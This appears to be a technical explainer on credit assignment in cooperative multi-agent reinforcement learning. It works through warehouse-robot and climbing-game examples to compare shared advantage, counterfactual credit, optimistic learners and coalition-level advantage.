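# Coalition-level advantage allocation in cooperative multi-agent learning: whether it makes agents act on joint value

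## Team reward, advantage and individual credit

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to do a job together. An agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a unit in a strategy game or a language model working alongside other language models. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) defines the field by the condition that all agents share a single reward, which depends on what they do together. This shared reward is the team reward, and the joint value is the expected total team reward that the agents' combined behaviour earns.

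A team reward measures how well the group did without showing how much each agent contributed. Working that out is the credit assignment problem. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a warehouse where three agents carry a fridge, a fourth does nothing, and all four receive the same reward. The problem is old, but language-model agents have renewed interest in it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 core methods for assigning credit in language-model training between January 2024 and July 2026, only four of which deal with multiple agents.

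Most methods evaluate either the whole team or one agent at a time. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces core credit assignment (CORA), which evaluates the actions of subgroups of agents, called coalitions. It divides the learning signal so that a promising coalition's actions are still reinforced even when the team did badly. Whether this makes agents act on joint value depends on what a learning signal can change.

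### Three robots and two aisles

In this example, three warehouse robots, A, B and C, move parcels for an hour. Each picks the main aisle or the side aisle. A robot in the side aisle moves 4 parcels whatever the others do. The main aisle is faster but narrow, so robots there slow each other down. The team reward is the total number of parcels moved.

| Robots in the main aisle | Parcels per robot there | Parcels per robot in the side aisle | Team total |
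|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | – | 15 |

The best arrangement puts exactly one robot in the main aisle.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions: for each thing it might observe, a probability for each action. Suppose every robot starts out by tossing a fair coin. The eight combinations of aisles are then equally likely, and the team can expect (12 + 3 × 18 + 3 × 16 + 15) / 8 = 16.125 parcels. That figure is the state value, V: what the team can expect from here under its current policies. The action value, Q, is what it can expect once the agents have taken a particular set of actions, which in this one-hour job is just the total in the table. The advantage is the difference,

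A = Q − V.

The joint action with one robot in the main aisle has an advantage of 18 − 16.125 = +1.875. The joint action with all three in the side aisle has an advantage of −4.125. The advantage compares a joint action with the team's current average, so the same joint action can have a positive advantage early in training and a negative one later, when the average has risen.

Real tasks run over many steps, so V(s) is the expected sum of all rewards from state s onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agents first take joint action a and then follow their policies. Real agents also tend to see only part of the state, which Amato models as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Solving this model exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas a fully observed problem with one decision-maker takes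 polynomial time. Nobody solves large cases exactly, so researchers use learning methods that improve the policies gradually, with no guarantee that the final policies will be good.

### The update

The methods at issue here are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of each agent's policy directly. In the form that Ji and colleagues use, the expected change for agent i points in the direction

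E[ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) × Aᵢ ].

Here πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ after observing oᵢ. The gradient ∇ log πᵢ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The agent's credit, Aᵢ, multiplies this gradient, so a positive credit makes the action more probable, a negative credit makes it less probable, and a larger credit in either direction produces a larger update. The dispute over credit assignment is about which number to use as Aᵢ.

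The plainest version, an algorithm by the name of REINFORCE, puts in the raw sum of rewards. For the robots this means that every action gets a push upwards, because every total is positive, and the better actions merely get a bigger push. This works on average, but it's noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, and the remedy is free for a simple reason. An agent's action probabilities always add up to one. If the same number b multiplies the gradient whichever action the agent picks, the average push is

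Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) × b = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇ 1 = 0.

The pushes from b cancel on average as long as b does not depend on the agent's own action. It may depend on the state and on the other agents' actions. V meets this condition, so replacing Q with Q − V reduces the noise without changing the average update.

Outside toy examples, V and Q are unknown, so training uses a learned estimate of them. This estimate is called the critic, and it is usually a second neural network trained to predict future reward. The policy network is called the actor. The critic is used only to evaluate actions during training, and afterwards the agents use only their actors.

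### Separate learners and separate actors

The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the agents won't have when they act. Amato classifies methods by whether training and execution are central or decentralised. With central training and execution, one controller picks everyone's actions, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three robots choosing between two aisles have 8 joint actions, while ten have 1,024. With decentralised training and execution, each agent learns alone. The most common arrangement is central training with decentralised execution, where training uses whatever central information is available and each agent then acts on its own observations.

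A fully independent learner and a separate actor trained with a central critic both act alone, but they learn from different information. The independent learner has only its own observations, its actions and the rewards it receives. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) build such a learner for comparison, with a critic that estimates value from that one agent's history and action. They argue that it struggles to learn strategies that depend on interaction, or to estimate its own contribution to the team's reward. The centrally trained actor gets its credit from a critic that takes as input the global state and, in some designs, the actions of every agent on the team.

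Agents trained by a method labelled "independent" can still share a good deal. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compares an independent method with a central one, and the two differ only in what goes into the value network. In both, the agents share the reward, and identical agents share network parameters. The central input made little difference in most of the paper's StarCraft battles. In the card game Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards, the central and independent methods scored about the same with two players (averages of 23.9 and 24.0), but the central method did better with five (23.0 against 20.8).

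A critic needs more than the reward to assign credit to individual agents. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves this with two systems in which two agents each toss a coin. The first agent's coin determines the reward in one system, and the second agent's coin determines it in the other. In both systems the reward is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so nothing computed from the distribution of rewards alone can distinguish an agent that fully determines the reward from one that has no effect on it. An independent learner does a little better because it also has a log of its own actions, but it needs many trials to find the correlation between those actions and the reward.

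Coalition credit, as Ji and colleagues propose it, needs the central critic. Their algorithm, CORA, trains networks that take in the global state and the joint action, and evaluates them on hypothetical joint actions in which some agents keep the actions they took and the others redraw theirs from their current policies. A fully independent learner doesn't have its teammates' actions or a function that can evaluate these substitutions. The results for CORA therefore apply to separate actors with central training, not to agents that learn independently.

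### Pay for one's own output

The most natural way to give the robots individual signals is to reward each for the parcels it moves itself. When A is already in the main aisle and C is in the side aisle, robot B moves 4 parcels in the side aisle or 6 in the main one, so joining A raises its reward by 2. The team total falls from 18 to 16, because A moves 4 fewer parcels once B arrives, and B's reward doesn't count that loss. If C then joins them, its reward rises from 4 to 5 while the total drops to 15. A robot earns a higher reward in the main aisle whatever the other two do (10, 6 or 5, compared with 4 in the side aisle), so learners that keep improving their own reward all end up there, moving 15 parcels when they could have moved 18.

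A difference reward repairs this. The idea comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA, who used it in a line of work on what they called collective intelligence. An agent's difference reward is the team total minus what the total would have been with that agent's action replaced by some fixed default:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ for the default. Let the default be the side aisle. When A is already in the main aisle, B's difference reward for joining is 16 − 18 = −2, and for staying out it is 0. B stays out. When the main aisle is empty, a robot that enters it gets 18 − 12 = +6.

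The choice of default hardly affects the ranking. If the default is a robot parked in its bay, moving nothing, the comparison total is 14 with A in the main aisle and C in the side aisle. B now gets 16 − 14 = 2 for joining and 18 − 14 = 4 for staying out. Staying out is still better by 2 because the subtracted term doesn't depend on B's choice. When B switches aisles, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team total, so B can't raise one while lowering the other.

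Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call this property "factored" and limit it to changes by one agent while the others stay put. Suppose all three robots are in the main aisle, moving 15 parcels. Any one of them would raise the total to 16 by leaving, and would also raise its own difference reward. If all three leave in the same hour, the total falls to 12. A difference reward guarantees that no agent profits by hurting the team given what the others do, but it doesn't coordinate the agents.

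The same paper tests the idea on a larger version of the two-aisle problem. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6), which is highest at six visitors (about 2.2) and close to nothing in a crowd. The agents learn from nothing but the rewards they received on earlier visits. Wolpert and colleagues tried three rewards and looked at a typical week after 2,000 weeks of learning:

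- With an equal share of the night's value as pay, the agents spread evenly over the week, about 24 a night, and the weekly total was 3.25.
- With the team total as everyone's reward, it was 6.01.
- With difference rewards it was 13.05, close to the best possible. Six agents went on each of six nights, and the other 132 crammed into the seventh.

Maximising the total requires that last pattern, even though it is bad for the 132 and no agent rewarded by the value of its own night would accept it.

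The middle result is more informative about credit, though. The team total is also factored, trivially, because the reward and the joint objective are the same quantity. Agents that learned from it eventually converged on the optimum, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as agents with difference rewards. Wolpert and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because the effect of one agent's choice is hard to detect in a sum that 167 others also change. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare the problem to stock options, which align every employee with the company but motivate better in a small firm than in a big one, where nobody can see how their own work affects the share price.

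### Shared advantage and counterfactual credit

Modern methods mostly keep the team reward and vary how they assign credit to each agent. The simplest choice is a shared advantage, where every agent gets the whole team's advantage as its own credit. The best-known example is MAPPO, the central method in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. It is a multi-agent form of PPO, a policy-gradient method that clips each update so that a single batch of data can't move a policy very far. MAPPO's critic estimates V from global information, and each agent's update uses the resulting advantage. The credits can differ slightly between agents, because Yu and colleagues often give the critic some features of the particular agent along with the global state, but the calculation doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's.

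At the start of training, the robots choose their aisles by coin toss. Suppose that in one hour A and B pick the main aisle and C picks the side aisle. The total is 16 and the average is 16.125, so the shared advantage is −0.125 and all three actions become slightly less probable. This penalty is fair for A and B, which were in each other's way, but wrong for C, which made the best choice it could given where the others were.

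Counterfactual credit asks about each agent separately. It is the team's result minus what the result would have been, on average, had this agent acted as it usually does while the others did exactly what they did. Foerster and colleagues introduced it to deep reinforcement learning in a method known as COMA, for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)).

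The sum runs over every action a′ᵢ that agent i might have taken, each weighted by its probability. For robot A in the hour just described, with B in the main aisle and C in the side aisle, the total is 16 if A takes the main aisle and 18 if it takes the side aisle. A's usual behaviour is a coin toss, so the average is 17 and the credit is 16 − 17 = −1. B's credit is the same. For C the alternatives are 15 and 16, the average is 15.5 and the credit is +0.5. Here are the three signals for that one hour:

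| Credit | A (main aisle) | B (main aisle) | C (side aisle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output minus its average (5.375) | +0.625 | +0.625 | −1.375 |
| Shared advantage | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Counterfactual credit | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |

Pay for own output gets every sign wrong, judged by what each robot could have done for the total.

Counterfactual credit is a difference reward that uses the agent's average behaviour in place of a fixed default. Wolpert and Tumer had already described this version, which they called "aristocrat utility", and found that as an agent learns from the reward, its average behaviour changes, which changes the reward itself. Foerster and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the subtracted term only as a baseline in a policy gradient. The baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action in that sample, so its effect on the gradient averages to zero.

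COMA's expected update is therefore the same as the one from the shared advantage. Foerster and colleagues prove this as part of their convergence proof for COMA, and Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) prove the matching result for difference rewards in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*. The robot example shows the same equality. When A takes the main aisle and B and C toss their coins, A's shared advantage is +1.875 a quarter of the time, −0.125 half the time and −1.125 a quarter of the time, which averages to +0.125. Its counterfactual credit is +3, −1 and −0.5 with the same frequencies, which also averages to +0.125. With enough samples, A would learn the same thing from either signal, but the signals differ in how much they vary around that average. For a standard policy with one adjustable parameter, the variance of A's single-sample update is about 0.90 with the shared advantage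 and 0.70 with counterfactual credit.

Reducing the variance by a fifth is a small improvement, but the reduction grows with more agents and with agents whose actions have little to do with each other. *Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods* (2021) works through the extreme case, in which one of two agents has no effect on the result. Under a shared advantage, that agent's average credit is correctly zero, but in any finite batch its credit includes random variation from the other agent's actions, which makes its policy drift. With an exact critic, its counterfactual credit would be zero in every sample.

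The practical benefit is less clear than the theory suggests. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small StarCraft battles against a version that differed only in using V as the baseline. COMA won more often on all four, by between 4 and 10 percentage points (81 against 71 per cent with five marines a side, for example). Yet Yu and colleagues cite a later benchmark in which COMA lost by a clear margin to methods of other families, and their own MAPPO, which does not differentiate credit between agents, did very well. On a football drill with three attackers, MAPPO scored in 88 per cent of attempts, against 8 per cent for QMIX, a method that learns to break the team's value down into individual ones. The critic may be part of the explanation. COMA needs a good estimate of Q for every joint action, including ones the team has hardly tried, and Castellini and colleagues point out that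 the training targets for such a critic keep moving as its other estimates change. Finer credit based on a poor estimate can easily be worse than crude credit. They prefer to take differences of the reward itself, which is easier to learn. *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) also trains agents on difference rewards, because a shared reward "obscures each agent's contribution".

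Zhao and Xie write the COMA and MAPPO credits in one formula, as Q minus a baseline that averages over the actions of a set of agents. The set is one agent in COMA and all agents in MAPPO. In their example, a fridge needs three robots, but neither credit measures the joint contribution of a group of three, which coalition methods try to do.

### Objective, credit and behaviour

Confusing the objective, the credit and the behaviour leads to mistaken arguments about cooperation among learning agents. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise. The credit is the number that scales an agent's update after one sample. The behaviour is what the agents do after training.

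Rewarding each agent for its own output changes the objective. A robot rewarded this way learns to maximise its own parcels, and if it learns perfectly the team ends up with 15. The shared advantage and counterfactual credit keep the team reward as the objective. Difference rewards also have the same expected update as the team reward, even though each agent receives a different number and, as Castellini and colleagues note, they formally turn the task into a game with separate rewards. To tell whether agents with individual signals also have individual goals, one has to check how those signals affect the average update. The cancelling argument covers any credit that equals the team's result minus a term the agent's own action doesn't affect. A rule that divides the team's advantage by some other principle may or may not have that form.

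Having the right objective also doesn't guarantee that agents will act on it. The convergence proofs for these methods guarantee a local optimum at best, under assumptions about the critic that large neural networks don't strictly meet. The bar agents rewarded with the team total had the right objective, but after 2,000 weeks they were earning less than half of the possible reward. Similarly, a robot that idles while its teammates carry the fridge, known as a "lazy agent", needn't have had a selfish objective.

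CORA changes how credit is assigned and leaves the team reward unchanged. Ji and colleagues train every agent to maximise the same expected sum of team rewards, so the objective is already joint value. Dividing the advantage among coalitions can't make that objective more cooperative, but it can change which actions become more probable after a given sample, how noisy the updates are, and perhaps which policies the agents finally learn.

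## How independent learners settle on a poor joint action

Agents that share one reward never disagree about which outcome is best, but they can still learn a joint action that is worse for all of them than another they could have had. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed this with a game small enough to work by hand, which they called the climbing game. Two agents each choose X, Y or Z at the same moment, and both receive the number where their choices meet:

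| | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays X | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays Y | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays Z | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (X, X), which gives a reward of 11. The agents don't know the reward table and have to learn by playing repeatedly.

At first, both learners choose roughly at random. Against a random partner, the row player's X averages (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33, its Y averages −5.67 and its Z averages +1.67. The column player's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and +3.67. Both learners therefore drift towards Z, the only action that never brings a penalty. As they do, each meets a partner playing X less often, and X gives a positive reward only when both play it.

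Independent learners can settle on a poor joint action through relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer actions that do tolerably with any partner over those of the best joint action. This can happen without penalties. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give a game with rows 10, 0, 0; 0, 5, 6; and 0, 6, 7. With a random partner, the actions average 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so the action that could earn 10 looks worst. They also note that the problem requires at least three actions per agent. With two actions and a shared reward, any payoff for mismatched actions that pushes one agent towards the worse joint action pushes the other away from it, so a random partner can't mislead both.

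The improvements to credit described so far don't help. The average payoff in the climbing game under random play is −3.44, so under a shared advantage the row player's average credit is −2.89 for X, −2.22 for Y and +5.11 for Z. Counterfactual credit has the same averages, so it also makes X less likely, but with less noise. A more accurate critic wouldn't help either, because even an exact critic would give these numbers. They are correct for a partner that plays at random, but they don't reflect what the partner could learn to do.

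### Equally good choices and moving targets

Miscoordination is a different problem, which arises when several joint actions are equally good but combining parts of different ones gives a worse result. In the simplest case, two agents earn 10 if they both choose X or both choose Y, and nothing otherwise. Each action averages 5 against a random partner, so neither looks worse than the other, and the only difficulty is settling on the same one. The three warehouse robots have this problem too, because it doesn't matter which of them has the main aisle to itself. Under coin-toss play, the team averages 16.25 parcels when a given robot takes the main aisle and 16 when it takes the side aisle. If all three robots acted on that average, they would crowd into the main aisle and move 15 parcels.

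Language models that have never trained together also miscoordinate. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two models choose once, without communicating, and eleven joint actions give the maximum payoff. DeepSeek V3.2 chose option 6, the midpoint of the options from 2 to 10, reasoning that a partner would probably pick the midpoint too.

Independent learners face a moving-target problem because each treats its teammates as part of the environment, and that environment changes whenever a teammate learns a new policy. Estimates based on earlier play may therefore become wrong. Exploration makes this worse. If each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 10 per cent and ten agents, that is 65 per cent, so most rounds give misleading feedback to the agents that aren't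 exploring. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, warn that exploration can destroy a good policy the agents have already found.

A partner that always plays at random shows how these problems differ. Its behaviour never changes, so the learner no longer faces a moving target, but Z still has the best average in the climbing game. In the matching game, X and Y are now equally good, so neither is a mistake. Of these problems, only relative overgeneralisation makes a learner with accurate, up-to-date averages avoid its part in the best joint action.

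Real tasks combine the problem of agreeing on a joint action with relative overgeneralisation. Claus and Boutilier's other test, the penalty game, pays 10 for (X, X) or (Z, Z), 2 for (Y, Y), a penalty k when one agent plays X and the other Z, and nothing otherwise. When k is zero, the agents only have to agree on X or Z. When k is below −8, Y has the highest average payoff against a partner who acts at random, so the agents also face relative overgeneralisation.

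### What the first experiments found

Claus and Boutilier used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the reward for each action and moves that estimate a little towards each new reward from that action. Their agents chose actions almost at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate.

In the climbing game, the agents began with (Z, Z), as the averages predict. Against a partner playing Z, the row player earns 6 with Y and only 5 with Z, so it switched to Y. The column player then switched to Y as well, which raised the payoff to 7, and both stayed there. An agent that tries X alone from (Y, Y) gets −30. (Y, Y) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. Claus and Boutilier give conditions under which such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, but their result doesn't guarantee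 that it is the best one. If the partner uses only X and Y, the row player prefers X only when the partner plays X at least 47 per cent of the time.

The experiments also included agents that could see their partner's actions and so learned the value of all nine joint actions, but this made little difference. These agents had learned that (X, X) gave a reward of 11, but they still rated each of their own actions by averaging over what the partner usually did.

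Matignon and colleagues later ran 500 trials per method. Plain Q-learning ended on (X, X) in 16 per cent of them. In the penalty game with k at −100, it reached a best joint action in 97 per cent, but this result depended on tuning. Exploration depended on a "temperature" that shrank by a fixed factor each round. In a separate set of 1,000 trials, the success rate was 96.6 per cent with a factor of 0.997, 73.4 per cent with 0.998 and zero with 0.9. A learner may therefore solve one of these games only because someone found the right exploration schedule.

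### Taking bad outcomes less seriously

A low reward for X in the first rounds mostly reflects a partner that hasn't learned anything yet, so in one family of remedies each learner gives bad outcomes less weight than good ones. The agents keep their shared reward, with no attempt to determine which of them was responsible for what.

Distributed Q-learning, from 2000, is the extreme version. An agent raises its estimate for an action when that action earns more than before and never lowers it, so the row player's estimates end up at 11, 7 and 5. To deal with ties, the agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the top estimate, so a team tends to stay with the first good joint action it finds. The method provably finds the best joint policy in environments without randomness, and it reached (X, X) in every one of Matignon and colleagues' trials.

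Hysteretic Q-learning is milder. It has two learning rates, a larger one, α, for good surprises and a smaller one, β, for bad ones:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) if r ≥ Q, and Q ← Q + β(r − Q) if r < Q.

(In tasks with several steps, r includes the estimated value of what comes next.) Matignon and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 in the climbing game. Against a random partner, the upward and downward pushes on the row player's estimate for X balance when

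0.1 × (11 − Q) = 0.01 × (30 + Q) + 0.01 × Q,

which gives Q = 6.67. The same sum gives 4.76 for Y and 4.17 for Z. X comes out on top even though the partner is still playing at random, and hysteretic learners also reached (X, X) in all 500 trials.

A lenient learner ignores most low rewards at first and takes more of them into account over time. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent each time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its estimate for that action, but learns from a lower one only with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where θ controls how long the leniency lasts. With θ at 10, that probability is 0.2 per cent at first and 63 per cent after about 1,240 uses. The estimate therefore stays close to the best reward early on and moves towards the average later. Lenient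 learning solved the climbing game in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, compared with 1,661 for plain Q-learning.

### Optimism in policy gradients

These methods were developed for small games in which an agent can store its estimates in a table. Policy-gradient methods such as MAPPO, which came to dominate larger tasks, use nothing similar and fail in the same way. *CURO* (Shi and Liu, 2022) reports relative overgeneralisation in both policy-gradient and value-learning methods. Its remedy is to train agents on easier versions of the task with altered rewards, then transfer what they learned to the original task.

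*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes a much smaller change. It sets every negative advantage in MAPPO to zero, so good outcomes still make actions more probable but bad outcomes have no effect. At the random start of the climbing game, this raises the row player's average credit for X from −2.89 to +5.96, just below Y (6.63) and above Z (5.11), so the player could still come to favour X.

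The tests used episodes of 25 rounds. MAPPO earned 175 an episode, or 7 a round, which is the reward for (Y, Y). Two relatives of MAPPO that update the agents one after another earned 175 and 150. The optimistic version earned 275, the maximum. In the penalty game, with penalties from −25 to −100, it earned 250 and the other three earned 50. A learner can visit (X, X) many times and still conclude that X is bad on average, and general exploration methods didn't solve this problem. One that added random noise to the advantages and one that steered the agents with a shared hidden variable both earned 175 in the first game and 50 in the penalty game.

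The gains carried over to bigger tasks, including the cooking game Overcooked and simulated bodies whose joints are controlled by different agents. Optimistic MAPPO beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. In one kitchen, a baseline learned to leave all the deliveries to one of the two cooks, while the optimistic pair learned to circulate, which was quicker. On the simulated bodies, the method learned more slowly at first because it discards everything it could have learned from bad outcomes. Ji and colleagues later compared CORA against it.

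Zhao and colleagues prove that the best policy is a fixed point of their update, so agents that reach it stay there. This does not prove that agents will reach it, and they can also get stuck at a poor equilibrium. Suppose both agents play Y 99 per cent of the time and X the rest, so the team averages 6.27 a round. If negative advantages are set to zero, the average credit is 0.72 for Y and only 0.05 for X, because X beats the team's average only when both agents play it in the same round. This kind of optimism therefore has to work before the agents settle.

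### Assuming the best of teammates

With a critic that estimates the value of joint actions, an agent can rate each of its own actions by the best reply its teammates could make, rather than averaging over what they currently do. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses this method. For each action the agent might take, the critic evaluates every combination of teammates' actions and keeps the highest value. The policy gradient then uses advantages computed from those values. In the climbing game, the row player rates X at 11, Y at 7 and Z at 5, whatever its partner is currently doing.

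Assuming the best of the other agents makes sense because every agent wants the same outcome. The assumption also applies to games where the agents have separate rewards but agree on which outcome is best, such as the stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 2 each if they both hunt smaller game. If they choose differently, the one hunting the stag gets nothing and the other gets 3. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, hunting the stag averages 2 and hunting smaller game averages 2.5. If each hunter assumes the best of the other, each expects 4 from the stag and 3 from smaller game, so both hunt the stag.

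Over five training runs per task, Pareto Actor-Critic was the only method that reached a best joint action in all three of the larger matrix games: the climbing game with two agents, a version with three, and the penalty game. MAPPO failed both climbing games. Friends-QL, which makes the same optimistic assumption but uses Q-learning, solved the climbing games but failed the penalty game, because one agent would aim for one of the two best joint actions while its partner aimed for the other, and they got −100. Optimism can therefore overcome relative overgeneralisation but still leave agents miscoordinated. Claus and Boutilier found the same problem in 1998, when agents that rated actions purely by the best case did badly in the penalty game. Their agents reached a best joint action every time once they weighted the best case by how likely the partner was to choose the matching action.

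Christianos and colleagues also tested multi-step tasks. In one, two agents on a grid must push a boulder together, and both lose a little reward if either pushes alone. Pareto Actor-Critic earned more than any other algorithm, but its returns were negative for the first half of training because its agents kept trying to push together while they were still failing. In another, agents must work together to collect food, earning 1 for success and losing 0.6 for each failed attempt. With three agents, Pareto Actor-Critic got close to the maximum of 1. MAPPO got about 0.6, apparently because its agents never learned to collect food that needs all three of them.

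In the penalty game with a penalty of −100, Christianos and colleagues report that MAPPO found a best joint action, while Zhao and colleagues report that it didn't. Neither group explains the difference. Changing one exploration setting greatly changed the results for Q-learning, so I would not read much into any single success or failure on this game.

### Where results stand

Methods that solve the fixed climbing game have existed since 2000, but it remains a standard test because ordinary methods still fail it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) and *QSIM* (2026) both include it. Newer work mostly refines the idea of optimism. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), each agent samples possible next states and learns from those with the highest value. *Negotiated Reasoning* (2023)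 examines whether agents can provably avoid relative over-generalization, and separates the error in updating a policy from the error in carrying it out.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supply a theory that earlier methods lacked. They replace the average over joint actions with

(1/β) log E[ e^(βQ) ],

which gives extra weight to high values. When β is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and when β is very large it is the maximum. A small dose is enough for the climbing game: against a random partner and with β at 0.1, the row player's actions come out at 3.01, 2.59 and 1.96, so X already leads. Zhang and colleagues report more reliable coordination than both ordinary learners and earlier optimistic methods.

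### When the bad outcome was bad luck

All of this rests on the idea that low rewards come from teammates who haven't learned yet. Sometimes they come from chance, and then ignoring them is a mistake. Suppose (Y, Y) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. It's still worth 7 on average, but an agent that remembers only its best result now believes that Y is worth 14 and prefers it to X. Wei and Luke ran this version, another in which every payoff is random around its old average, and the original. They tuned each method for each version and counted how many of 10,000 runs ended on the best joint action:

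| Method | Fixed payoffs | One random payoff | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

The harm also occurs outside matrix games. Matignon and colleagues had two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a grid, with a penalty for colliding or attacking without support. Distributed Q-learning made about 25 captures per trial, compared with about 40 for hysteretic learning, and incurred nearly twice as many penalties. When four predators could see only roughly where the others were, agents using distributed Q-learning never learned to coordinate, while plain Q-learning did quite well.

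One remedy is to be optimistic only for a while, as lenient learners are. Teammates improve with practice, so rewards that are still low late in training are more likely to be due to chance. The table supports this, but Wei and Luke used a different θ for each game: ten million when the payoffs were fixed, a thousand when one was random, and ten when all were random. Someone who didn't know how random a task was would have to find the right setting by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues concede that misleading random rewards can trap their method too. They suggest shrinking negative advantages instead of deleting them, but leave the test with random rewards to future work.

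Another approach is to estimate how random the rewards are. Recursive FMQ does this by tracking how often an action earns its best reward so far. The more often it does, the more the agent relies on that best reward rather than on the average. In Matignon and colleagues' trials, recursive FMQ always solved the game with one random payoff and solved the fully random game 58 per cent of the time. The method works only for games with a single state.

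I think the most convincing reply is to average over chance outcomes and be optimistic only about teammates. An independent learner can't do this, because it can't tell whether a reward of −30 came from its partner's action or from chance. A critic that observes the joint action can learn that (Y, Y) is worth 7 by averaging the 14s and the zeros, and then take the maximum over the partner's actions. Pareto Actor-Critic has this structure, although the paper doesn't present it as an answer to the objection. Zhang and colleagues' theory has it too, since it applies the optimistic formula to actions and an ordinary average to the environment's transitions. Their decentralised algorithm, however, assumes that those transitions are deterministic.

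The joint critic's estimates for rarely tried joint actions are unreliable, as COMA's are, and taking a maximum over them favours the ones that are too high. Christianos and colleagues saw this overestimation when their critic relied on its own predictions after a single step, and they had to include several steps of real rewards to correct it. The search also grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents and four actions each, every action an agent considers can be combined with the other agents' actions in 4⁹ = 262,144 ways. Their less computationally demanding version adds up values for pairs of agents instead, but it failed the three-agent climbing game, probably because the best payoff there depends on all three agents at once.

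## When the joint action is poor but a subgroup's part was good

Ji and colleagues use a method that falls between averaging over the actions of all an agent's teammates and assuming the teammates act as well as possible. It holds fixed the sampled actions of some of the agents, called a coalition, and averages over what the others usually do. The resulting coalitional advantage can be high even when the joint action was poor.

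### The value of a subgroup's part

Suppose coalition C takes the actions a_C in state s. Its coalitional advantage is

A_C(s, a_C) = E[ Q(s, a_C, a_rest) ] − V(s),

where the agents outside C draw a_rest from their current policies. If C is the whole team, there is nothing left to average and this is the ordinary advantage. If C is a single agent, it is that agent's average result against its teammates' current behaviour, which is the figure that misled the row player in the climbing game.

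In the hour when robots A and B picked the main aisle and robot C picked the side aisle, they moved 16 parcels, slightly below the average of 16.125. We can value A and C's part by keeping their choices fixed and letting B toss its coin again. The total is then 16 or 18, which averages 17, so the coalitional advantage is 17 − 16.125 = +0.875.

| Robots that keep their actions | Expected parcels | Coalitional advantage |
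|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 16.25 | +0.125 |
| C alone | 16 | −0.125 |
| A and B | 15.5 | −0.625 |
| A and C, or B and C | 17 | +0.875 |
| All three | 16 | −0.125 |

A coalition's advantage, averaged over its own possible actions, is always zero, because averaging Q over the outsiders' actions and then over the coalition's gives the average over everyone's actions, which is V. Robots A and C have four equally likely combinations of actions. Their advantage is +0.875 in each of the two where they split up, −0.625 when both take the main aisle and −1.125 when both take the side aisle, and these four values add up to zero. A positive advantage therefore means only that the members' actions beat their own usual behaviour, given how the others currently behave, and not that the coalition is good in itself.

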